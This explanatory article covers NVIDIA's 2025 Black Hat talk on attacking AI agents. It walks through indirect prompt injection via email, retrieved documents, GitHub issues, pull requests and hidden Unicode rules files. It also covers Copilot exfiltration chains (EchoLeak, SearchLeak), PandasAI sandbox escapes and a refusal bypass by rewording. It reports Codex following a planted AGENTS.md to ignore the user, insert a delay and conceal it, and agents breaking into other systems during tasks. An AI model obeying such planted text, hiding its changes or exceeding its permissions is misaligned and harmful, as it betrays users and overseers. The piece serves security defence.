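# "From Prompts to Pwns": NVIDIA's 2025 Black Hat talk on attacking and securing AI agents

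## The talk and its model of how agents are attacked

*From Prompts to Pwns* (2025) is a talk about how outsiders can take control of AI agents and how developers can limit the damage. ("Pwn" is hacker slang for taking over someone else's machine.) Becca Lynch, an offensive security researcher at NVIDIA, and Rich Harang, a principal security architect there, gave it on 6 August 2025 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. The slides are public, and a recording came out in February 2026.

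Both speakers belong to the NVIDIA AI Red Team. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does, and NVIDIA says this one examines AI systems before they reach production. In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at the previous year's Black Hat, Harang (2024) said he had helped to test and secure "dozens" of systems at NVIDIA. The 2025 slides list ten team members. One of them, Kai Greshake, was a lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced the kind of attack that most of the talk is about.

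The red team demonstrated its attacks on real products: Microsoft Copilot, the data-analysis library PandasAI, Anthropic's computer use demo and the code editor Cursor. The attacks had no victims, and Lynch and Harang call them "internal assessments and proof-of-concept exploits" in the description that accompanies the recording. For the attacks through code repositories, the team built a fake Python library as the target, as NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* explained two months later. Lynch and Harang showed that each attack can work but gave no success rates.

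### Models, agents and tools

A large language model (LLM) takes text as input and produces text as output. An application's developer usually writes standing instructions for the model, called the system prompt, and the user adds a question. The application then joins the system prompt, the question and any documents it has fetched into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that the model processes.

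On its own, a model can only return text. It affects the outside world through tools, which are functions that do things such as run a command, send an email or fetch a page. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out.

Lynch and Harang define "agent" broadly. An application counts as an agent if it feeds the model's output back into further model calls, or if it acts as the user with authority the user has delegated. An assistant that goes through an employee's mailbox on the employee's behalf is therefore an agent, even if it never runs a program.

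### Prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. In Lynch and Harang's example, a developer's system prompt restricts the model to answering the user's question. The user types a request surrounded by fake markers, which make it seem that the user's text has ended and the developer's has resumed. The model then prints its private instructions. This is embarrassing for the developer, but NVIDIA's February 2025 framework, *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, rates the impact as limited because such attacks typically affect only the attacker's own session.

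Indirect prompt injection lets an attacker affect other people's sessions. The slides illustrate this with a chatbot that answers questions about a company's products. The model's general training data doesn't cover the current range, so the application looks up relevant entries in a product catalogue and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who can write to the catalogue adds an instruction to send anyone who asks about a certain product to the attacker's website. When a customer asks about that product, the application fetches the planted text with the rest of the entry, and the model replies with the attacker's link. The customer has little reason to be suspicious, because the question was ordinary and the answer came from the company's own chatbot.

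Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and tested it on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They found that text hidden from human readers on a web page could steer the chatbot when a user had the page open beside it. They also named emails and code repositories as likely carriers, and both appear in NVIDIA's demonstrations two years later. They compared a model that processes retrieved text to a computer that runs a stranger's code.

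Many developers label a catalogue entry as data, but the label is only more tokens in the same stream. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), a report from the conference, likened the attack to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks that comparison is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database engine never treats it as a command. An LLM has no such partition, because it computes a likely next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore expects that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

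There is now some direct evidence that writing style affects how a model represents text more than the label does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four models. They used identical training text under every label ("user", "tool" and so on), so the classifiers could learn only the trace left by the label itself. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The "user" score stayed between 76% and 88%, when it should have collapsed if labels governed how a model represents text.

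The same score predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, keeping the planted request constant and varying the text around it. The success rate was 2% when the request scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. The classifiers covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models have not been tested.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports this view with a proof that perfect prevention of injection is impossible in models that put instructions and data through a shared representation without enforced separation. The proof does not rule out a defence that stops nearly every attack, or perfect prevention in a different architecture. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tests a step towards such an architecture by giving the system prompt, the user's text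 and the model's output separate streams. Two small models (4 and 7 billion parameters) trained this way resisted injection better than versions trained on the same data in one stream, without any training against attacks.

Clean separation would still leave a problem, since agents are useful partly because they take up new instructions as they work, such as those in tool descriptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that some deterministic mechanism has to decide when following such an instruction is safe. The red team reported in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) that the newest models are harder to manipulate, but that testers with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them.

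### The universal antipattern

Lynch and Harang set two conditions for an attack. The attacker's data must reach the model, and something downstream must act on the model's output, because a manipulated model does no harm by itself. The attack on the chatbot can't start if only trusted staff can edit the catalogue and no other untrusted data gets in. Even if it does start, the customer won't see the attacker's address if the application strips every link from the model's answers.

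From these conditions they build what they call the universal antipattern. (An antipattern, in software engineering, is a common design that predictably causes trouble.) It has three steps:

1. Untrusted input enters the system.
2. A component that an adversary can manipulate, such as an LLM, parses or alters that input.
3. The result passes to a tool or plugin, which acts on it.

At each step, a tester has something to find out: which inputs an attacker can control, what weaknesses lie downstream, and which tools the system invokes and where they run. Lynch emphasized the inputs. SC Media reported her as saying, "The real question is where untrusted data can be introduced," and the slides address this question for each product.

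In the catalogue case, the input is the doctored entry, the manipulable component is the LLM, and the tool is the web page that turns the model's text into a link a customer can click. Few developers would list this page as a tool, and Lynch and Harang warn them that they probably have more tools than they think. Their admittedly incomplete diagram includes front-end display and content logging as outputs, alongside code execution and the control of robots. Its inputs include web pages, tool descriptions, earlier conversation and messages from other agents. Memory that persists between sessions is both an input and an output, so an agent can store a planted instruction in one session and read it back in a later one, even after the page that carried it has gone.

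Calling the pattern "universal" is a broad claim. SQL injection also fits the three steps if the middle one is a carelessly written query builder, so the pattern is not specific to AI. With an LLM, though, the middle step is always present and nobody knows how to remove it. That leaves the first and last steps to defend, and the pattern is most useful as a reminder to list the places where they occur.

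The talk's model of attacks also assumes an attacker. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that went beyond their intended boundaries during long tasks, in some cases breaking into other companies' systems. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, which recounts these reports, traces the problem to the same abilities that let agents solve problems creatively. An agent can take a forbidden route to complete its assigned task without any planted text, so a search for untrusted input would miss this behavior.

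### Autonomy levels

Even when an attack fits the pattern, someone has to work out whether untrusted input can reach a given tool. The difficulty depends on whether fixed code or the model determines the route. NVIDIA sorts applications into four levels on this basis.

| Level | How the application proceeds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model | A hosted service for a single model |
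| 1 | Several calls run in an order fixed in advance | A pipeline that screens possible drug molecules |
| 2 | A model chooses between branches at predetermined points, with no loops | A company system that retrieves documents to answer questions |
| 3 | A model freely decides which tools to call and when, revises its plan, and decides when to stop | A computer use agent, which operates a machine much as its user would |

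The last level is much harder to analyse because a level 3 agent can take far more paths, as some illustrative numbers (not NVIDIA's) show. A fixed chain has one path. A workflow with three yes/no decisions has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so a reviewer can draw them all and check each for a route from untrusted input to a dangerous tool. A level 3 agent that chooses freely among five tools for ten steps has 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible tool sequences, and each further step multiplies that by five. This count ignores differences in what the agent passes to the tools.

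The reviewer also couldn't dismiss most of those sequences as harmless. Suppose one of the five tools reads web pages and another runs commands. In about 6.1 million of the sequences, or 62%, the agent reads a page before it runs a command, so text on the page could influence the command. In a fixed chain, the designer can often prevent this by moving the sensitive step ahead of the untrusted one, but a loop has no fixed order to rearrange. For level 3, NVIDIA therefore relies on controls that work while the agent is running, such as taint tracing, which marks an execution once untrusted data has entered it.

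NVIDIA's levels measure how unpredictable a system is, not how dangerous it is. The company attributes the danger mostly to a system's tools. It counts a tool as sensitive if the tool needs the user's delegated authority or changes something physical, such as by making a purchase, sending an email, or setting a thermostat. A level 1 system with a sensitive tool may be fairly safe if the designer can keep untrusted data away from that tool. A level 3 system may also be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and its output is validated before use. Without sensitive tools, the main risk at any level is misinformation.

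The talk blurs this somewhat. Lynch and Harang advise developers to minimise autonomy wherever possible, and Witts (2025), in the conference report *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits*, reports that Harang described fully autonomous agents as the highest risk. The two positions are compatible, because autonomy does not make an email tool more harmful but does make it harder for the designer to know whether an attacker's text can reach that tool. Autonomous agents also tend to have powerful tools, because those tools make them worth running. A computer use agent, for example, as NVIDIA defines it, has the same permissions as the person signed in to the machine.

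By August 2026, NVIDIA had made the distinction sharper. It wrote that prompts, safeguards inside the model and the software that directs the agent all influence what an agent tries to do, while the environment it runs in determines what it can do. An attacker who controls the model's output can therefore do whatever that environment permits, which on a developer's laptop may mean access to nearly everything on it.

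## Microsoft Copilot and PandasAI: a planted email and a chat prompt that runs code

### The payroll email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats before answering, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but almost anyone can add to the mailbox it searches by emailing an employee.

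In Lynch and Harang's demonstration, an attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. They tell the model to make the user log in again if they ask about payroll, and then direct them to a certain address. Later, the employee asks Copilot where to find payroll information. Copilot's search retrieves the attacker's email, and Copilot asks for the employee's email address and password. After the employee enters them, Copilot provides a link that appears to lead to the company's payroll site. The link actually points to the attacker's server, and its URL contains the employee's username and password.

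This works because a web address can carry data after the name of the site, and a server can log every address a browser requests from it. If Copilot displays the attacker's address as a link, the browser sends the password when the employee clicks. If Copilot shows it as an image, the browser sends the password immediately, when it requests the address to load the picture. The markup on the slides combines a link with an image, and Witts reported that the credentials were sent through the image.

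The attacker needed the employee to supply the password because it was never in the mailbox for Copilot to find. Many people would hesitate to type a password into a chat window, but unlike an ordinary phishing email, this request comes from their employer's own software and arrives just after they have asked about something that might well require a login.

### Microsoft's fix and EchoLeak

According to Witts, Microsoft dealt with the payroll attack by redacting external links from Copilot's answers. It had already fixed a similar flaw in July 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes that flaw, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found, as invisible characters, in a link for the user to click.

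Redaction did not work for long. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported an attack called EchoLeak to Microsoft. It also begins with an email, but the employee doesn't have to type a password or click anything, because the attack steals information that Copilot can already read.

Microsoft had several protections in place, and Aim Labs found a way past each of them:

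- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email never mentioned AI, and its instructions read like a request to the human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a simple formatting language that has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one. The same gap existed for images, which browsers load without a click.
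- The Copilot page had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a browser may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and a Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft passed the stolen data to the attacker.

The email also had to turn up in Copilot's search, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with many sections. Each section had a heading that presented it as a guide to a common staff topic, such as leave of absence, and each repeated the instructions, so a question on any of those topics could bring up the email. Another instruction stopped Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee would have had little evidence pointing to it afterwards.

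Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack. The employee does have to use Copilot, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, makes explicit, but ordinary use is enough. Anything in the model's context could leak, including earlier conversation and documents that Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. Nobody is known to have used it against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores for the vulnerability, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

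When EchoLeak was disclosed, the programmer Simon Willison called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), another such attack on Copilot, which starts when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains instructions that Copilot's search page treats as the employee's own query, so the attacker doesn't need Copilot to retrieve a planted email. Copilot searches the mailbox and writes an image address containing what it found. Microsoft's safeguard neutralised such images only once the answer was complete, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went through Bing, an approved domain that would also fetch an outside address.

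Microsoft has patched SearchLeak too. Redacting links was still a reasonable response to the payroll attack, since it blocked the last step without requiring the model to resist manipulation. But the defence worked only if the filter recognised every way of writing a link and acted before the browser did, and if no approved domain would pass a request on to somebody else. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each exploited gaps in both the filter and the list of approved domains.

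### From a question to running code

PandasAI is an open-source Python library from Sinaptik AI that lets people ask questions about tables of data in ordinary language. If someone asks which five countries had the highest sales, an LLM writes a short Python program to work this out, the library runs the program, and the user gets the result as a sentence. The program runs on the host, the machine running the application, and by default it has the same access as the application.

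Whoever writes the question can therefore influence what the host runs. The NVIDIA AI Red Team met the problem while reviewing an analytics tool inside NVIDIA that used a third-party library of this kind, as NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* recounts. The team had to write a single message that would survive several stages of processing:

1. A guardrail restricted the tool to certain topics. Part of the message made the request look as though it had already passed this check.
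2. A preprocessing step extracted two values from the question, one for the data and one for the type of plot. The message made the model copy the attacker's text into the first of these.
3. That text reached the model that writes the code, and got it to return a program that the attacker had supplied.
4. The program escaped the restrictions that the library placed on Python code.
5. It then decoded a command and ran it on the host's operating system.

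The topic guardrail and the preprocessing step were probably part of NVIDIA's tool, not PandasAI, so an attacker might face fewer stages in other tools that use PandasAI. The fourth step matters most because the library was supposed to stop any malicious program the model had written at that point.

### Why filtering the code failed

PandasAI checked generated code before running it, blocking certain imports and keeping a list of approved libraries. This is a natural approach for a tool that needs only a few libraries for analysis and plotting.

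When a Python library imports another module, a program can often reach that module through the library. A malicious program can therefore use an approved data-analysis library to reach a module it has loaded, and through that module a function that runs operating system commands, without importing anything on the forbidden list. Programs can also assemble names while they run, so a filter that checks the code beforehand may miss a forbidden name.

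In version 2.4.0, the maintainers restricted libraries to specific functions, according to the changelog reproduced in Safety's *Pandasai*. This restriction could also be bypassed. In one of NVIDIA's published examples, the generated code has access to the list of permitted functions, so it adds an entry and then uses what it added.

In that example, NVIDIA replaced the LLM with a stand-in that returns the attacker's code whatever the question is, so it tests only the code checks. The test is fair because safeguards placed after the model are meant for cases where the model has already been manipulated. A model that is harder to manipulate would make such cases rarer but would not fix the checks.

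### Disclosure and the maintainers' response

Others raised the problem before NVIDIA did. Most of the dates below come from NVIDIA's account. The August 2023 entries are from GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) and *CVE-2023-39661* (2023), and the sandbox date is from the project's page for the change, ArslanSaleem's *feat(sandbox): adding docker sandbox* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | A researcher outside NVIDIA publicly reports the initial issue |
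| August 2023 | Two advisories appear: one for code execution through the prompt function, the other for code execution through the function that checks for jailbreaks |
| 27 June 2024 | NVIDIA reports additional issues to the maintainers |
| 16 July 2024 | The maintainers release their first mitigations |
| 22 October 2024 | NVIDIA brings in the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws |
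| 20 November 2024 | PandasAI confirms mitigations for NVIDIA's original demonstration |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA sends an updated demonstration that still gets through |
| 28 January 2025 | The project merges a Docker sandbox |
| 11 February 2025 | CERT/CC issues CVE-2024-12366 |

More than 21 months passed between the first public report and the CVE. NVIDIA thanked the maintainers for their responsiveness, which the record partly supports. They released mitigations within three weeks of NVIDIA's report, but these addressed a particular demonstration, and NVIDIA then produced another. One of the 2023 flaws was in the jailbreak check itself, which gave attackers another way in.

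OSV's *GHSA-vv2h-2w3q-3fx7* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives CVE-2024-12366 a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. In an assessment attached to GCVE's *CVE-2024-12366*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the potential technical impact as total but recorded no exploitation as of the day of publication.

In response, the maintainers added a security setting with the options "Standard", "Advanced" and "None", as CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) describes. They also offered an "Advanced Security Agent", which uses an LLM to judge whether a query could generate malicious code. PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* calls this a beta feature that may require a licence. Finally, the maintainers released the sandbox, which runs the generated code offline in a Docker container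 with limited resources and its own file system.

NVIDIA thinks attackers could get past the LLM check as well, and regards isolation as the only reliable boundary. It rates a sandbox in a Docker container on the application's own machine as medium risk, and a sandbox on a separate machine as low risk.

### What PandasAI does now

PandasAI 3.0 came out on 7 October 2025, two months after the talk. According to its migration guide, this version removed options including the security setting and the developer's own list of approved libraries, and the sandbox now handles security.

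The sandbox is off by default. To use it, a developer has to install an extra package, have Docker running, and connect the sandbox to the agent. PandasAI's documentation page *Agent* calls sandboxed execution "optional", and its first example doesn't use it. In late November 2026, PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* strongly recommended the sandbox for public applications, untrusted input, sensitive data and several other uses, but developers still had to turn it on.

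Without the sandbox, generated code runs directly on the host. A security researcher going by YLChen-007 reports in *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor* that version 3.0 also dropped the earlier checks for dangerous imports. The researcher ran a command on a test server that reproduced this part of PandasAI. The test shows that malicious code runs once it reaches the library, but not how likely a current model is to write it. *CVE-2026-4998*, a March 2026 entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), covers the same function in versions up to 3.0.0 and states that the vendor did not respond to the report.

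A default installation of version 3.0 therefore has less protection than the one NVIDIA broke into, because the old checks are gone and nothing replaces them. NVIDIA had shown that the checks didn't work, and they may have given developers false confidence, so removing them could be justified, but only if the sandbox took their place.

### Can users harm anyone but themselves?

The payroll attack uses indirect injection, and the employee can still stop it by refusing to enter a password. In the PandasAI attack, the attacker uses direct injection, so they can run code without deceiving another person.

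Users who attack their own session on a personal laptop generally harm nobody else. They could already run any Python program they liked, so persuading a chatbot to write one gives them no new power.

But when a company runs PandasAI on a server and lets customers or staff send it questions, those users are allowed to ask about some data, not to run commands on the company's machine. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application that solves mathematical problems by running code from an LLM. A malicious user could have the model write code that encrypts a connected database or sends back its contents. This would harm everyone whose records are in the database, even though the attacker typed only into their own chat. CERT/CC also warns that an attacker could keep access to the server or move on to connected services.

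The 9.8 score is based on this kind of deployment, where an attacker can reach the application over a network without an account or help from another user. It greatly overstates the danger that an analyst working alone faces from their own prompts.

Other people's data may still put the analyst at risk. Ecosyste.ms' *Code execution in pandasai* describes a flaw in the synthetic data generator in PandasAI versions up to 1.5.17. An attacker could describe a program in English in a table, and PandasAI would write the program and run it. If someone sent the analyst that table, the attacker's code would run on the analyst's laptop.

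## Cursor and computer use agents: attacks through code repositories

A computer use agent runs its commands on the user's machine with that user's permissions, whereas PandasAI often runs its generated code on a company's server.

### How a computer use agent works

Lynch and Harang's slides give the example of an agent asked to summarise the day's stock market trends and save them in a spreadsheet file. The user's machine sends this task to the company that hosts the model, along with a list of tools such as taking a screenshot, moving the mouse, typing and editing a file. The model chooses an action, and software on the user's machine carries it out and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose the next action, and the loop continues until the model indicates that the task is complete. Here, the agent takes a screenshot to find the browser, clicks on the address bar, types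 the address of a finance site and takes another screenshot to read the page. It then saves the figures and opens the file to check them.

The operating system treats a command from the agent like a command from the user, even though the model may run in a data centre. The agent needs the user's permissions to do much of the work people want from it, such as editing their files or running their programs.

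These are level 3 agents, so any web page they open along the way can influence what they do next.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that edits a project's files and runs commands. NVIDIA treats it as a computer use agent when its auto-run feature is on, although it works mostly with text and doesn't need to look at the screen.

### A false bug report

Outsiders can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on an open-source project hosted on GitHub. In its system prompt, Cursor told its agent that both contain useful information and that it should fetch the full details of any that looked relevant. An attacker can plant malicious content in an issue or pull request and wait for a developer's agent to find it. NVIDIA calls this a watering hole attack.

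The red team presented its fake library, PyCronos, as a data analysis tool. The team first prepared a reverse shell for Windows, a program that connects the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. They disguised the code until it got past basic Windows Defender protections, then put it in a public repository under an account name that suggested a link to PyCronos.

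Next they opened an issue claiming that the library's Windows integration was broken and that a certain command would reproduce the error. PyCronos had no Windows integration, and the command downloaded and ran the reverse shell. NVIDIA thinks a human reviewer would probably have noticed both problems.

The red team first tried this on Anthropic's computer use demo, with a user asking for help with the project's open issues. The agent opened the issue, read the command from a screenshot and ran it, which gave the team control of the machine. Reproducing an error is a normal first step in handling a bug report, so the planted command looked like part of the task. Anthropic had released the demo with a warning that prompt injection was possible and advice to run it only in an isolated environment. If a user had followed that advice, the attacker would have gained control of the isolated environment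 but not the user's everyday computer.

Cursor did better. It read the issue's text directly, recognised an attempt to download and run remote code, warned the user and refused to continue. NVIDIA concluded that some guardrail was scanning issues for malicious commands, though the model itself could have detected them. The two products differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that reading text is safer than reading screenshots.

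### A pull request that adds a package

The red team then moved the dangerous step out of the text that Cursor would read. Python projects commonly list the outside packages they depend on in a file, and developers install them all with one command. A package can contain a setup script that runs during installation. The team made a harmless-looking package for Windows support whose setup script downloaded the reverse shell, then opened a pull request that added the package to PyCronos's list.

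When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, the agent created a separate branch of the project, applied the proposed changes and installed the listed packages to test them. The setup script ran during installation and again gave the red team control of the machine.

Developers do all of this when they test a proposed change. Anyone reading the command in the false bug report could see that it would fetch and run a program. In the pull-request attack, the installation command referred only to the project's list of packages, and the malicious code was inside a package that the agent had not examined. A guardrail that looked for suspicious commands would have found only an ordinary installation command.

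This attack also needed very little prompt injection in the usual sense. The pull request didn't have to contain unusual instructions, because asking the agent to review it was enough to get the package installed. The attack still fits the talk's universal antipattern, because the pull request is untrusted input, the model decides how to test it, and the installation command acts on that decision.

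Another demonstration at the conference got around a refusal by rewording the request. SC Media reported that Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity asked Cursor, with auto-run on, to find the secret access keys in a repository. When Cursor refused, she asked it to find "apples", which she defined by the opening characters of a common type of access token, and it complied.

Agents can correct mistakes that would otherwise stop an attack. One of Lynch and Harang's slides shows an agent failing to install a deliberately bad package because the repository name is wrong, then working out a corrected name and trying again.

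### Instructions people can't see

An attacker can also hide instructions in files that a developer has already opened. In one of the talk's examples, a code comment that looks like an ordinary label also contains an instruction to the agent, apparently far enough along the line to be out of view. This harmless instruction tells the agent to begin every command by printing a phrase.

Cursor also reads rules files, in which developers describe in plain English how they want the agent to write code. These files can come with a project or be shared between developers, and the agent treats their contents as additional instructions. Lynch and Harang made one that appeared to contain only a short request for secure code. In the middle of the sentence, they hid further instructions in Unicode characters that the editor doesn't display. A person who opened the file would see nothing wrong, but the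 model could read the hidden instructions.

The presenters gave three versions of the hidden rule. One added a marker to the code every time the agent edited a file. Another made the agent display an image from an outside address at the start of each chat. Such an address can carry data out, as in the payroll email example. The third was an instruction to begin by running a particular command, with an innocent command placed before it as cover, and to invent a reason for the user to approve it.

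The security company Pillar had already found this weakness, which Karliner (2025) named the "Rules File Backdoor" in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* in March 2025. SC Media reported that Pillar tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with a hidden rule to add an outside script to the files they wrote. When asked for a web page, both added the script without mentioning it to the user.

According to the timeline Paganini published, Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility and kept to that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub likewise replied that users must review Copilot's suggestions. That position is reasonable for the finished web page, where anyone can read the added script, but much less so for the rules file, because users can't review characters that the editor doesn't show.

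### Command approval and auto-run

At the time of the talk, Cursor normally asked the user before running a command. Cursor described such guardrails as its "primary protection" while it continued to work on prompt injection itself. For the PyCronos attacks, NVIDIA assumed that the user had turned on auto-run, which lets the agent run commands without asking.

Approval would help most against the false bug report, where an attentive developer could see that the command downloads something. It would help less against the pull request, because the agent would ask to install the project's packages just after the developer requested a review that might well require doing so. Approval also works only if people read the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them.

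Developers can reduce approval prompts with an allowlist of commands that run without one. Cursor gives package installation, the step that the PyCronos attack used, as an example of what to allow. Cursor also warns that the list is "best-effort, not a security boundary". Docker (2026) describes CVE-2026-22708, a Cursor flaw that Pillar disclosed in January 2026. When auto-run used an allowlist, the flaw could let a dangerous action run without an approval prompt.

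NVIDIA told Cursor about the auto-run problem in May 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Cursor responded by letting users disable the feature. According to SC Media, Lynch said the company had added optional safeguards but had not mitigated the problems. By October, companies could turn auto-run off for their staff or restrict it to an allowlist. Developers could also run agents in containers on Cursor's servers instead of on their laptops.

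Cursor has since changed its defaults. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company retired the option to approve every command on 22 May 2026, although an empty allowlist has the same effect. A week later it introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. Auto-review works as follows:

1. Commands on the allowlist run immediately.
2. Other terminal commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits.
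3. A classifier, which is a small language model, reviews whatever remains. If it blocks an action, the agent can try another approach or ask the user.

Cursor acknowledges that the classifier can allow something the user would have blocked. Developers can still choose "Run Everything", which has no sandbox, classifier or approval prompts.

Under Auto-review, the PyCronos package would probably install in the sandbox without a prompt. The setup script shouldn't be able to write freely outside the project or connect to an arbitrary server, though the default network rules allow connections to GitHub and the main package registries. The script could still read many of the user's other files, because Cursor allows this by default. If the sandbox blocked the installation, the agent could retry it outside the sandbox, and the outcome would depend on the classifier. A developer who had put package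 installation on the allowlist might lose these protections when the agent installed PyCronos.

Cursor's *Agent Security* page still states that terminal commands need approval by default, which is hard to reconcile with Auto-review. The page recommends using a basic text editor instead for repositories that a developer doesn't trust.

### Codex and the malicious dependency

The red team later combined a malicious package with an instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a test on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in an isolated container and looks there for files named AGENTS.md, which serve much the same purpose as Cursor's rules files.

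The team built a small Go program that printed a greeting and depended on a malicious library. When the library ran, it checked for a setting found in Codex's environment, and did nothing more on an ordinary developer's machine. Inside Codex, it wrote a new AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to insert a five-minute delay into the program, ignore the user's request and not mention the change.

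The user asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex added the delay instead and kept the greeting as it was. In a comment, it also told any AI that summarised the work not to mention the delay, and the summary of the resulting pull request omitted it. Codex had no internet access during the test, but the altered code could still leave the container as a normal pull request.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how the attack went beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether the developer would see the change in the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. NVIDIA answered that an AI agent can adapt an attack to its surroundings and that manual review has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA conceded that this was "a fair assessment", since a malicious dependency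 already lets the attacker run code.

The concession seems right for this demonstration. The library was part of the program and could have delayed it without Codex. Codex did add to the attack by changing the project's own source code, a change that would remain after somebody removed the library, and by giving the reviewer a misleading summary. But a developer who read the changed lines would have seen a five-minute delay in a very short program.

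OpenAI's argument is weaker when applied to the pull-request attack on PyCronos. In the Codex case, the project already depended on the malicious library, but the PyCronos attacker had only proposed a dependency. Nobody had accepted the proposal, and the attacker could not run code on anyone's machine until Cursor installed the package.

A weaker version of the objection does apply, because a developer who tested the pull request by hand would have run the same setup script. Running a stranger's code on a work machine was dangerous long before AI agents. But Cursor removed the pause in which a careful person might have looked at the new package, and it installed the package when the user had asked only for a review, which many people would take to mean reading. How much this adds to the risk depends on how often developers already test strangers' changes without looking at them first, which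 NVIDIA's experiment did not measure.

### The Cline release

The closest real counterpart involved Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, and began with a bug report. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude on GitHub's servers, with permission to run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt.

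The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could get from an issue title to Cline's release system:

1. The title tells Claude that it must install a helper package before it can continue. As with PyCronos, installation runs the attacker's code.
2. That code has few permissions of its own, but it shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, so GitHub deletes the older, legitimate files.
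3. The attacker puts doctored files in their place.
4. The nightly process loads those files, and the attacker's code can steal the tokens that Cline uses to publish software. The nightly tokens also worked for full releases.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted code every time. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on 9 February after getting no substantive reply.

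Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the flaw and that Cline failed to act on Khan's report. Within 30 minutes of Khan publishing his findings, Cline removed the vulnerable agent and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. The management page it checked showed no active tokens. Khan passed on an anonymous claim that some stolen tokens still worked, and Cline assured him that it had replaced everything.

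At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the tool. The only change from the previous version was an added step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and deprecated the unauthorised one minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Automated build systems also download packages, so this isn't a count of people affected. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

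How the attacker got the token is less certain. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done through the issue-sorting agent. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February, and signs that somebody had tampered with the cache, possibly using a tool Khan had published. He called the agent the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. He only presumes that the same person published the February release.

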